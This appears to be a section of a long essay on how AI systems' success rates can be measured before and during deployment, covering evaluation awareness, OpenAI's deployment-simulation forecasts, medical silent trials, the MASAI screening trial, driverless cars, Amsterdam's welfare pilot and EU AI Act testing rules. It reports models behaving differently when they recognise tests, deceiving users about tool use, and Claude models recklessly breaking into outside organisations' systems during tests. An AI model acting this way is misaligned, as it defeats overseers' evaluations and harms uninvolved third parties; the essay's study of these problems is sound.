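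If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results don't reliably predict its behaviour in use. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of the requests it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. It recognises 99% of tests, but mistakes 5% of real requests for tests. It will break the rule in 0.05% of tests and 4.75% of real requests, which is 95 times as often. Three hundred trials without a failure would normally rule out a failure rate above 1%, but this model would get through 300 tests without a failure 86% of the time.

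Most tests are easy for a model to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked it, in a fresh session, whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of records from real ChatGPT conversations. Often the test was recognisable from its format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

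A model that can identify a test when asked may not notice one while it is working, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was in a test. They found such remarks in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in two groups of tests for scheming and cheating, and in 0.018% of real conversations. The true figures could be higher, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down. A remark also does not prove that the model changed its behaviour. But a developer who sees a good result in such a test can't be sure it would have been as good in ordinary use.

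### Rehearsing a release with real conversations

Real requests contain few signs of a test, so the OpenAI team built a test out of them. They call the method deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
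4. Count how often each known kind occurs, and use that rate as a forecast.
5. After release, count again in real conversations and compare the result with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues tried this on releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They used another model to count cases in 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about having used a tool. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at what had happened after release, although the forecasts include a later improvement to the method. They made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

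The researchers compared deployment simulation with an older method, Challenging Prompts, which reuses requests that had made previous models misbehave and covers only forbidden content. For categories of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Challenging Prompts was right 54% of the time, little better than chance. Across all kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by that much, deployment simulation was right 84% of the time.

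The gap is large, but the comparison covered only nine categories of forbidden content and three changes of model, so it could have included at most 27 forecasts. It is also understandable that Challenging Prompts did poorly. Requests that an old model handled badly are good for checking whether its developer has fixed those faults, but they are of little use for finding ordinary requests that only the new model handles badly.

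Predicting the size of each rate was harder. Besides Challenging Prompts, the researchers used a very simple rival, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. The table shows in how many categories deployment simulation came closer to the real rate:

| Rival forecast | Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | Rate changed by less | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
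| Challenging Prompts | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| No change from the previous model | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 | 11 of 20 |

Averaged over all 20 categories, deployment simulation was no more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same. It did better where rates changed a lot, which is where a developer most needs a warning. But the developer learns which rates those were only after release, so a forecast of a large change might be a real warning or an error in the method.

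In the study, forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be perfect. This is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model. A forecast that the common ones would stay common and the rare ones rare would also have a high correlation.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Deployment simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own real conversations. Because the model and requests were the same, any difference from the real rate had to come from the test set-up. This accounted for most of the largest errors, and with a perfect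 set-up the biggest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that their software generated replies differently from the live service. They say they have since fixed this, and forecasts for later models will test whether they are right.

Deployment simulation reduced evaluation awareness, with all three of the study's measures within a factor of 2.6 of their level in real conversations. The search for new misbehaviour also worked in the one case available. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which the behaviour first appeared. Calculator hacking was fairly common, though, so this one success is weak evidence of how well the search would find rarer misbehaviour.

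Any method that samples ordinary use can still miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. If 700 million people each had one conversation a week with the model, the failure would occur about 70 times a week. Developers therefore still need tests designed to find disasters, even if a model can recognise many of them.

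Agents are harder to test before release than chatbots because they take actions. A coding agent may issue hundreds of commands, each depending on the result of the last, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test was meant to predict. The OpenAI team instead had a second model simulate the replies of the agent's tools, and tested this on about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI's own staff. A third model was shown pairs of real and simulated records and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated record 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult a copy of the code, the original record, past tool replies and read-only network services. It is encouraging that the simulation can look real to another model, but this is weaker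 evidence than a forecast that proves correct.

The method also needs a predecessor that people used in much the same way. If a new model can do something that no earlier model could, the old conversations will contain no requests for it. Forecasts are therefore likely to be least accurate for models that differ most from their predecessors.

Outsiders cannot see OpenAI's user conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of misbehaviour 63.9% of the time. An outside auditor could use WildChat to get a rough idea of a model's risks, but not to check a developer's figures closely.

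Even an accurate forecast of this kind would answer only part of Robbins's question, because it gives only the rate of known misbehaviours. A reply can avoid all 20 of them and still get someone's tax wrong. An accountancy firm could adapt the idea by running a new model on last year's requests and having its accountants mark the answers, which would give a success rate for the firm's own mix of tasks. This would work best for requests that need only one reply. In a longer exchange, the client's next message depends on what the model has just written, so it can't be taken from an old record.

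### Approving uses one at a time

If a model has no single function, regulators or buyers could approve particular uses of it rather than the model itself. A hospital might seek approval to use a model to summarise discharge notes. That task has inputs, outputs and a standard of success, so the hospital could test the model on a few hundred notes, much as it would test a mole classifier. The model would then be one component inside an enveloped machine.

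Epoch already does something similar. It dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. It can do this without knowing how good the model is at anything else. (Dropping such tasks also means that the published averages understate how much of Epoch's work the models can do.)

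This is the most promising approach to knowing a success rate, but it is labor-intensive. If a model has 1,000 common uses, and each requires 300 test cases that take an expert ten minutes to mark, approving all the uses would take 50,000 hours. Each new version would require repeating at least some of that work, and Anthropic's customers used three versions of Claude Fable in the second half of 2026. Bengio and colleagues also consider comprehensive testing before release very difficult, because one model can support so many applications in so many sectors that developers and regulators struggle even to keep track of them.

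A model approved for one use also has to be kept to that use. Customers can type anything into a shop's chatbot, including a question about their medication, and a model that can discuss the shop's returns policy can probably answer it. The shop would have to block such questions or test the model's answers to them. Nobody could list and approve every use of a public chatbot that invites all kinds of questions.

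Approving each use separately may also miss a weakness they all share. Suppose 20 hospitals, banks and schools each test their own use of the same model and find it acceptable. If the model has a fault that none of the tests triggered, it could cause trouble in all 20 places at once. Other dangers, such as a model's ability to help someone plan an attack, depend little on the approved use, and whoever releases the model is better placed to test for them than each hospital is. A hospital can learn how often its summaries will be right by testing that use, but somebody still has to examine the model itself.

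### Judging tests by their predictions

A buyer faced with dozens of benchmarks might ask which of them have predicted later performance. Psychologists say an entrance exam has predictive validity if applicants who do well in it later do well on the course. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) propose applying this idea to AI agents by measuring how closely their ranking on a benchmark matches their ranking on new tasks.

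Patel and colleagues take their main evidence from a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. Teams could see their scores on a public set of tasks, and the organisers then scored them on a hidden set. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both sets put the teams in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated. The correlation was 0.69 for planning, among 20 teams, and −0.13 for carrying out the work, among 13 teams. With so few teams, the plausible values for the second figure run from about −0.64 to 0.45, and Patel and colleagues treat it as only suggestive evidence that the public ranking failed to predict the hidden one.

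They describe three ways to test whether a ranking carries over, in order of difficulty. Testers can hold back some tasks of the same kind, rank agents on one kind of equipment and see whether the order holds for another, or reword the tasks without changing their meaning. They then sketch a score for each agent:

PV = αȲ − βσ − γIQR

Here Ȳ is the agent's average score on the benchmark, σ measures how much its rank moves between these three tests, and IQR, the interquartile range, measures how uneven its results are from task to task. An agent that does fairly well everywhere could therefore beat one with a higher average but erratic results. Patel and colleagues have not yet set the weights α, β and γ, so nobody knows whether the score would help a buyer choose better. They have said in advance that they would be wrong if, for example, rankings on old and new tasks mostly had correlations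 of 0.85 or more, because ordinary leaderboards would then be good enough.

A buyer can't learn a model's success rate from a ranking, even a good one. In the planning part of the competition, average scores fell by 11.3 points on the hidden tasks, though the teams stayed in roughly the same order. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge put models in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.90, but reported two to three times the true success rate for the newest ones. A ranking can be enough for choosing between models, but a buyer deciding whether to use one at all needs to know how often the best one fails.

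Deployment simulation goes further than hidden tasks, which are also still tests, because its last step compares each forecast with what happened in real use. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish both figures with every model, which over several releases would show how accurate each method has been. Most forecasts for the GPT-5 series fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate. A buyer who sees a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 conversations should therefore be prepared for anything from 2 to 50, and possibly for a larger error, since one forecast was wrong by a factor of 21.

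## May a system be deployed in order to learn how well it works?

OpenAI learned that one of its forecasts for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low only after it released the model and measured the actual rate. Researchers also cannot learn in a laboratory how often driverless cars kill people in ordinary traffic, or whether tired doctors will ignore a program's warnings. Yet Robbins considers it unethical to use a system outside a testing environment before anyone knows how often it is right. If people can learn that rate only through such use, this principle seems to forbid them from ever learning it.

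Robbins's exception for testing environments could solve the problem, depending on what counts as one. A sensible definition would include clinical trials and exclude Rite Aid's pilot. Limiting the exception to places where the outputs can't hurt anybody would rule out clinical trials, because doctors in a trial treat real patients according to what the program reports. Extending it to any use that a company calls a test would let in the pilot, although Rite Aid allegedly never measured how many alerts were false.

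### Society as a laboratory

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Introducing an experimental technology is an experiment on society, whether or not anyone calls it that, because some of its effects will surprise even people who tried hard to predict them.

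The usual response to not knowing a technology's effects is to try to predict them better, but David Collingridge described a problem with this in 1980. People can still change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do, and by the time they know, they may depend on it too much to change it. Van de Poel instead proposes introducing the technology gradually, watching what happens and correcting it along the way.

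Earlier writers on engineering ethics wanted to make such experiments depend on informed consent, as in medicine. Van de Poel finds this unworkable. It may be impossible to identify everyone whom a technology could affect, and asking each of them would give every individual a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. Van de Poel therefore starts from four broader principles of medical ethics and derives sixteen conditions from them:

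| Principle | Conditions for a responsible experiment |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | There is no other reasonable way to learn the same thing. Somebody monitors the results and protects privacy. The organisers can and will change or stop the experiment. They contain risks as far as is reasonable, expand in deliberate steps, avoid locking society into the technology, and do not weaken its ability to cope with surprises. |
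| Doing good | It is reasonable to expect social benefits. Everyone involved knows who is responsible for what. |
| Respecting autonomy | The subjects know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw. Democratically legitimate bodies have approved it. |
| Justice | Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or benefit particularly. Hazards and benefits fall fairly. Harm is reversible, or the victims receive compensation. |

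The first condition preserves much of Robbins's claim. A hospital that has thousands of old photographs with confirmed diagnoses may not use its patients to learn what it could learn by testing the system on those photographs. But once it has exhausted such tests, it may deploy the system without knowing the success rate, if it also meets the other conditions.

Some of the conditions are hard to meet outside a laboratory. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* points out that treating a new technology as a real experiment implies that somebody could stop it. A company can quickly recall its own taxis, but a developer that lets anyone download a language model can't take back the copies. It can also be difficult for participants to withdraw. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the framework to AI at work, where an employee who refuses to take part may have to look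 for another job.

The condition about benefits is also rather weak. Van de Poel asks only for a reasonable expectation of benefit, because nobody can weigh benefits against risks before knowing the size of either. Almost every vendor expects its product to do good, so the condition excludes very little unless "reasonable" requires the vendor to have some evidence. Van de Poel also describes the conditions as a framework for argument rather than a checklist, and says that other moral reasons can override them. Two people could therefore apply all sixteen conditions to the same product and disagree about whether to release it.

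### When experts disagree

Medical researchers have a narrower rule for deciding when a trial may begin. A doctor owes each patient the best available treatment, so it would be wrong to assign half the patients to a treatment the doctor knows is worse. A trial is therefore ethical only when there is "equipoise", meaning real uncertainty about which treatment is better.

Taken literally, this requirement would prevent almost every trial. Researchers test a new treatment because early results look promising, and by then they usually have a preference. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman calls the literal version theoretical equipoise. It requires the evidence on each side to balance exactly, so one more patient's result could upset it.

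Freedman instead proposes clinical equipoise, which depends on the views of the whole community of experts. An investigator may prefer the new treatment and still run the trial, as long as other competent doctors prefer the old one and have evidence for their view. The trial must also have a good chance of settling the dispute. Equipoise ends when the results are so strong that no open-minded doctor who knew them would still choose the treatment that did worse.

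A developer has to test a mole classifier before clinical equipoise can exist, because until then dermatologists have no evidence to disagree about. Freedman considers it unethical to run a trial of a remedy that no experts support, and gives the discredited cancer treatment Laetrile as an example. Good results on old photographs could persuade some dermatologists that the classifier beats current practice while others remain doubtful, and a trial would then be justified.

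A pilot that doesn't count errors can't meet the requirement to settle the dispute. Rite Aid's pilot allegedly didn't count them. Freedman also criticises trials run under conditions so controlled that the results don't help ordinary doctors. The same criticism applies to tests on hand-picked photographs.

Equipoise is harder to apply outside medicine. In a medical trial, the patients who bear the risk also stand to gain, since either treatment might be better for them. A person wrongly flagged for welfare fraud by an algorithm gains nothing from being flagged, even if experts honestly disagree about whether the algorithm would save the city money. A trial of the algorithm therefore needs a further justification, such as evidence that the present method flags even more innocent people.

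### From old records to live patients

Medicine has a rough sequence for introducing an AI system, and each step exposes patients to the system a little more. Researchers first run it on old records, then conduct a silent trial, then let a few staff use it under supervision, and finally compare it with ordinary care in a randomised trial.

*The silent trial* shows how much the second step can reveal. The researchers had developed a model to detect obstructive hydronephrosis (kidney swelling caused by a blockage) in infants. On old data, its AUROC was 0.90. When they ran it silently on new patients, with no doctors acting on its predictions, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further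 silent trials.

Silent trials are also useful for choosing settings. The NHS team that ran chest X-ray software in shadow mode used the results to configure it and to prepare its safety documents. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds that researchers should use this stage to check for bias between groups of patients and to try the system on difficult images, such as those distorted by metal implants. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a review that found no formal guidance on silent trials in healthcare. A hospital could use the term for a study that follows 2,000 patients until each has a diagnosis, or for one that only logs outputs for a fortnight.

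In supervised use, staff see each output and decide what to do with it. According to *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, this produces evidence that a silent trial can't, such as how often staff accept, edit or override the outputs. But a high acceptance rate could mean either that the system is usually right or that the staff have stopped checking.

A randomised trial then tests whether patients do better with the system than without it. It is the most informative step, but *AI as an intervention* notes that it is expensive. Few hospitals could afford a trial for every update to every program, so they need the cheaper steps to eliminate bad systems first.

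### Breast screening in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, shows what this sequence can achieve. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and radiologists are scarce. Studies of old mammograms suggested that radiologists could use a program called Transpara to decide which images were worth a second reading. Between 87% and 90% of the cancers found by screening were in the tenth of images that the program rated most risky.

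In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a computer randomly divided the women into two groups after their X-rays. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images, as usual. In the other group, the program Transpara gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the program also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images. A radiologist always made the final decision.

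Tests on old images could not have shown how well this would work, because that depended on how radiologists would read an image once they knew its score. The researchers hoped the score would make radiologists more alert to cancer in high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms about the rest.

Sweden's ethics authority approved the trial and waived written consent. Invitations to screening told women about the trial and let them opt out, which 127 of the first 80,160 did. The researchers also planned a safety check after 80,000 women had taken part. Ordinary screening found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and the researchers could halt the trial if the rate in the AI-supported group was as low as 3. At the check, the rate was 6.1 per 1,000 in that group and 5.1 in the control group, so the trial continued.

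The most important result, the number of interval cancers, took longer to obtain. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a woman's clear screening result and before her next appointment, or within two years of her last one. They tend to be more aggressive, and a good screening programme should leave few of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final figures for nearly 106,000 women. The detection rates in the first row come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

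| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial (82 interval cancers against 93), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Because the method saves so much work, the researchers had decided in advance that it would pass if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%, and it passed narrowly. Radiologists did about 44% fewer readings.

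The rise in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not all be beneficial. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so a method also scores higher if it finds extra cancers that would never have harmed anyone. Lång and colleagues raised this concern at the safety check, when the AI-supported group had 60 cancers that had not yet invaded surrounding tissue and the control group had 38. Reassuringly, sensitivity was also higher for invasive cancers in the final results.

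The safety check came late, after about 40,000 women had received AI-supported screening. If that screening had detected 3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5, radiologists would have missed about 80 cancers that ordinary screening would have found. A check after 20,000 women across both groups would have shown about 30 cancers in one group and 50 in the other, a large enough difference to raise the alarm. The clinic did monitor how many women radiologists called back for further examination, and a fall in that number could have given an earlier warning of missed cancers.

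It makes more sense to count trials like MASAI among Robbins's testing environments, even though they can harm people. Read strictly, Robbins's claim would rule out MASAI, since nobody knew in April 2021 how many cancers the new procedure would miss. That seems too harsh, because the researchers had learned what they could from old images, a radiologist read every mammogram, and the organisers counted the misses and were prepared to stop.

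The results apply to one reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists, one make of X-ray machine and one version of Transpara. Many Swedish regions had already begun to introduce AI-supported screening when Lund University announced the final results. A region with newer software or less experienced staff is using AI under different conditions from those in the trial. Lång and colleagues plan to keep the trial's images and run updated versions of Transpara on them.

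### The cost of waiting

A sequence like this takes years, and people may die in the meantime. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that estimates how many. In one scenario, driverless cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020 and improve with experience to become about 90% safer by 2035. In another, regulators keep them off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. By 2070, the early cars have saved 1.1 million American lives and the late ones 580,000. The difference averages 26,000 lives for each year of delay.

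The result doesn't depend on one lucky set of assumptions. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios that varied how fast people bought the cars, how fast the cars improved, and how much safer ordinary cars became. Early release saved more lives in the long run in all of them, and in most it also saved more in the short run. (Kalra's spouse was running a company that develops self-driving vehicles. RAND disclosed this and says neither he nor his employers influenced the work.)

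This is a strong argument against demanding perfection, but Robbins demands only that people know the success rate. Kalra and Groves's model assumes that the early cars are 10% safer. A regulator deciding about a real car doesn't know whether it is safer, and Kalra acknowledged that nobody had an accepted way to find out before the cars were in wide use. By the formula in the earlier RAND report that Kalra co-wrote, showing that cars cause 10% fewer deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving, nearly 190 times as far as Waymo's cars have driven without a driver.

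Defenders of early release can respond that uncertainty of this size puts relatively few lives at risk. Over 51 billion miles, human drivers would kill about 556 people. Cars that were 10% safer would kill about 500, and cars that were 10% more dangerous about 611. Either difference is small compared with the 26,000 lives a year that would be lost to delay under the model. A much more dangerous car could be identified sooner. Cars twice as deadly as human drivers would kill about 22 people in a billion miles instead of 11, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

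The response works if the developer already has good evidence that the car isn't far more dangerous than a human driver, somebody is counting crashes, and somebody can take the car off the road. Closed tracks, simulations and supervised driving can supply the evidence. Counting crashes and withdrawing cars are easier for a company that runs its own fleet than for one that has sold a million cars. Kalra also warned that a backlash against even a fairly safe car could halt the industry, and thought the best time for release was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

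Developers of language models can argue for gradual public release on similar grounds, since no test team can foresee everything that millions of users will ask. A developer could release a model to a few thousand people, fix what goes wrong, and then give more people access.

The potential harm depends on how much use grows at each stage. After n uses without a serious failure, the rule of three gives an approximate upper bound of 3/n on the rate of such failures. If the next stage has k times as many uses, it could have up to about 3k serious failures, whatever the value of n.

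| Growth from one stage to the next | Serious failures that a clean record still leaves plausible |
|---|---|
| 2 times | about 6 |
| 10 times | about 30 |
| 1,000 times | about 3,000 |

Doubling the number of users at each stage is a safeguard if the developer would notice a failure and the new users resemble the old ones. A developer that moves from a thousand testers to a million customers gets little protection from the first stage.

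The argument for using an untested system is strongest where people have no good alternative. The earlier example of system B showed that when present practice is bad enough, even the worse version of an untested system is an improvement. Van de Poel notes that the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for medical research, similarly lets doctors try an unproven but promising treatment when no effective one exists, though van de Poel's own sixteen conditions include no such allowance.

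The allowance could easily be applied too broadly. A remote clinic without a dermatologist may still be able to send photographs to one, and a patient who would otherwise have waited a month for an appointment is worse off if the classifier wrongly clears a melanoma. The clinic should also record what happens to its patients, so that the next clinic can't also claim that nobody knows how well the classifier works.

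### Safer than which driver?

Driverless cars also endanger people who never chose to ride in one. Sparrow and Howard (2017) treat this as the main moral consideration in *When human beings are like drunk robots*. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others. Sparrow and Howard conclude that it is unethical to sell driverless cars until the cars are safer than human drivers. By the same reasoning, they conclude that human driving should become illegal once driverless cars are safer for third parties.

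Sparrow and Howard agree with RAND about a car known to be 10% safer than human drivers. Neither asks for perfection, and Sparrow and Howard say that governments should want driverless cars as soon as these would reduce road deaths. They disagree with RAND about a car that is still a little worse than human drivers but would improve with use. Someone who looks only at the total number of lives could release it now to save more lives later. Sparrow and Howard would refuse, because the pedestrians it killed this year would be sacrificed for other people's safety later.

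Sparrow and Howard also face the problem of the unknown success rate. They hold that nobody may sell driverless cars until the cars are safer than human drivers, but they expect good data on this comparison to arrive very quickly once the cars are on the roads. Developers can collect data before selling the cars by testing their own on public roads with trained staff at the wheel. This still puts other road users at risk, but the risk is smaller, and the company can stop the tests at once.

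Ordinary customers would make poor supervisors. Sparrow and Howard argue that a person watching over a car that is 99.9% reliable will soon stop paying attention. They cite research in which people needed at least 2 seconds, and sometimes more than 30, to understand the situation well enough to take over. Professionals such as airline pilots and test engineers are better at staying attentive, though not perfect. A period of supervised use therefore offers much less protection if the supervisors are customers who bought the car to avoid driving.

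"Safer than human drivers" is also ambiguous, because a small group of young or reckless drivers causes most deaths. If 100 drivers cause 100 crashes and the worst 10 cause 60 of them, the other 90 average 0.44 crashes each. A driverless car that averaged 0.9 would be 10% safer than the average driver, but if the other 90 drivers switched to it, they would crash about twice as often.

Sparrow and Howard think that governments should still accept such a car, because waiting for one that beats the best drivers would sacrifice many people to protect a few. That is true only if the car replaces dangerous drivers as well as careful ones. A regulator would therefore need to know who is likely to use it.

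### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

The city of Amsterdam ran a more careful experiment than Rite Aid or Michigan, and ended up abandoning the system. "Smart Check" was an algorithm to help decide which welfare applications needed investigation. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, it was trained on historical data and used 15 pieces of information about each application to label it "research-worthy" or not. An employee then checked the result. The city tried this on live applications in a pilot planned for April to July 2023, and would then decide whether the new method was better for the people of Amsterdam.

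By then the city had put years of work into the system. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, which carries an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the city revised the algorithm after early tests produced biased results. A council of citizens advised on the system's design and use, according to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024). Lighthouse Reports says that when a reporter asked for the code and documents, the city handed over everything immediately because it was confident that the system was fair.

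In the pilot, however, some biases remained in the results for real applicants, including one against women. The city concluded that the system was still neither fair nor effective enough, and scrapped Smart Check.

The pilot succeeded as an experiment. It had a time limit, a stated question and measured results, and the city accepted an answer it didn't want after spending a great deal of money. It also met several of van de Poel's conditions that Rite Aid ignored, since the public could find out about the algorithm and citizens had a say in it. Revising the algorithm until it looked fair on old data had not made it fair to new applicants, and the city learned this before adopting it permanently.

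The pilot still exposed people to risk. Anyone applying for welfare probably needs the money soon and is badly placed to object to an experiment. The city might have reduced that risk with a silent trial, in which the algorithm scored live applications while staff worked as before. The city could then have seen whether the algorithm flagged women more often than men with similar applications. It could not have learned whether the algorithm was right about the applications that only the algorithm flagged, because staff would not have investigated them. To find out, the city could have had staff investigate a small random sample of those applications, with safeguards against delaying anyone's payments.

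### When a test harms outsiders

Robbins's exception assumes that a testing environment is safe. That is easy to ensure for a mole classifier, which can only label photographs, but harder for an AI agent, which takes actions.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which tests of Anthropic's Claude models affected outsiders. An outside partner had built the tests to measure how well the models could break into computer systems. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet, and they broke into other organisations' systems. Those organisations had not agreed to take part and had nothing to gain from the results.

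The mistake in the set-up explains only part of what happened. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns started from points in the same episode. Anthropic's own checks before release had not indicated behaviour this serious.

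Nobody was watching the tests closely enough to stop them in time. Anthropic found the first three cases by searching records afterwards. The fourth happened in January 2026, and the company discovered it only in August. In van de Poel's terms, the tests lacked both containment and monitoring. These matter at least as much in a test as in ordinary use, because testers often switch off a model's usual safeguards to see what it can do, as Anthropic had done here. The company has since tightened its monitoring and set requirements for partners who run such tests.

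Anthropic thinks that sealing off the test environment would have prevented these four incidents. But some testers want a model to have real access, since a sealed environment may not show how it would behave outside. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access during a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

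## What testing does the law require before use?

Laws that require testing before use seldom specify how well a system must perform. They differ on who sets the required level, who checks the result, and whether anyone must test the system again once people rely on it.

| Rules | Must somebody measure a success rate before use? | Who sets the required level? | Who checks? | Must somebody measure again in use? |
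|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The maker | Usually the maker, with outside bodies for some systems | Yes, the maker |
| US medical devices | Usually some test evidence, but often no clinical study | In most cases, an older device | The regulator | Not routinely |
| US federal agencies, high-impact uses | They must test, but need not reach any particular rate | The agency | A reviewer inside the agency | Yes, where feasible |
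| US advertising | Only if the seller makes a claim | The claim itself | The regulator, usually afterwards | No general duty |
| US frontier models | No, the tests look for dangerous abilities | Not public | The government | Not public |

### A pass mark that the maker chooses

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit duty to test. The duty applies to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and catching cheats in exams. The second is AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need safety approval under the laws listed in Annex I. A mole classifier would normally belong to the second group.

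In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 9* requires the provider, usually the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, to test the system before anyone buys or uses it. The provider must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Fixing the threshold in advance stops a company from choosing 85% after seeing a score of 88%. But the article sets no numerical threshold itself. It also requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but gives no scale for judging it.

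Article 15 in the same edition is just as open-ended. High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", which Recital 74 ties to their purpose and to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The provider must state the accuracy, and the measure it used, in the instructions. Under Article 13, the instructions must also include any known circumstances that could affect the figure and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. A buyer should therefore receive a success rate and some idea of where it applies, which is more information than Rite Aid allegedly requested.

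Suppose two companies sell software that detects cheating in exams. The first decides that its product must clear at least 99.5% of honest students. In testing it clears 99.2%, so the company has to improve it. The second company sets its threshold at 97%, and its product clears 98%, so the company can release it. The product that passed would wrongly accuse 200 out of 10,000 honest students, compared with 80 for the one that failed.

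Article 9 has no minimum number of test cases either. If the second company had tested its software on only 50 honest students and the software had wrongly accused one, the score would still be 98%. But the 95% confidence interval would run from about 89% to 99.6%, so the software might falsely accuse one honest student in ten.

A regulator could still object that 97% is not "appropriate" for software that can end someone's education. Keeping numbers out of the Act also makes sense, because no single figure would suit both exam software and an X-ray program, and one chosen in 2024 might already be too low. European standards bodies are supposed to write more precise technical standards, but they are late. Until they finish, companies have little guidance on where to set their thresholds, which leaves careless ones a lot of room to set them low.

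### Who marks the test?

For most of the sensitive uses on the list, the company also checks its own work. *Article 43* prescribes this "internal control" for every category except biometrics. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* explains that the company examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the system complies. No outsider has to repeat the test or look at the results before the system goes on sale.

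Makers of biometric systems may also use internal control if they have fully applied the official standards. Otherwise, they need a "notified body", an independent organisation that a government has approved to assess products. Products such as medical devices follow the procedure in their own laws, which often involves a notified body too. In Europe, a mole classifier will therefore usually get an outside check that exam software will not. The Commission can extend outside checks to the other uses, depending partly on how well internal control works.

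A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", but the worst unexpected failures in earlier cases often came from using a system in a new place. The sepsis model that did poorly in Michigan had not been redesigned before it was used there. A provider must test for the intended purpose, including the intended context of use, but Article 9 does not require each hospital to run its own test.

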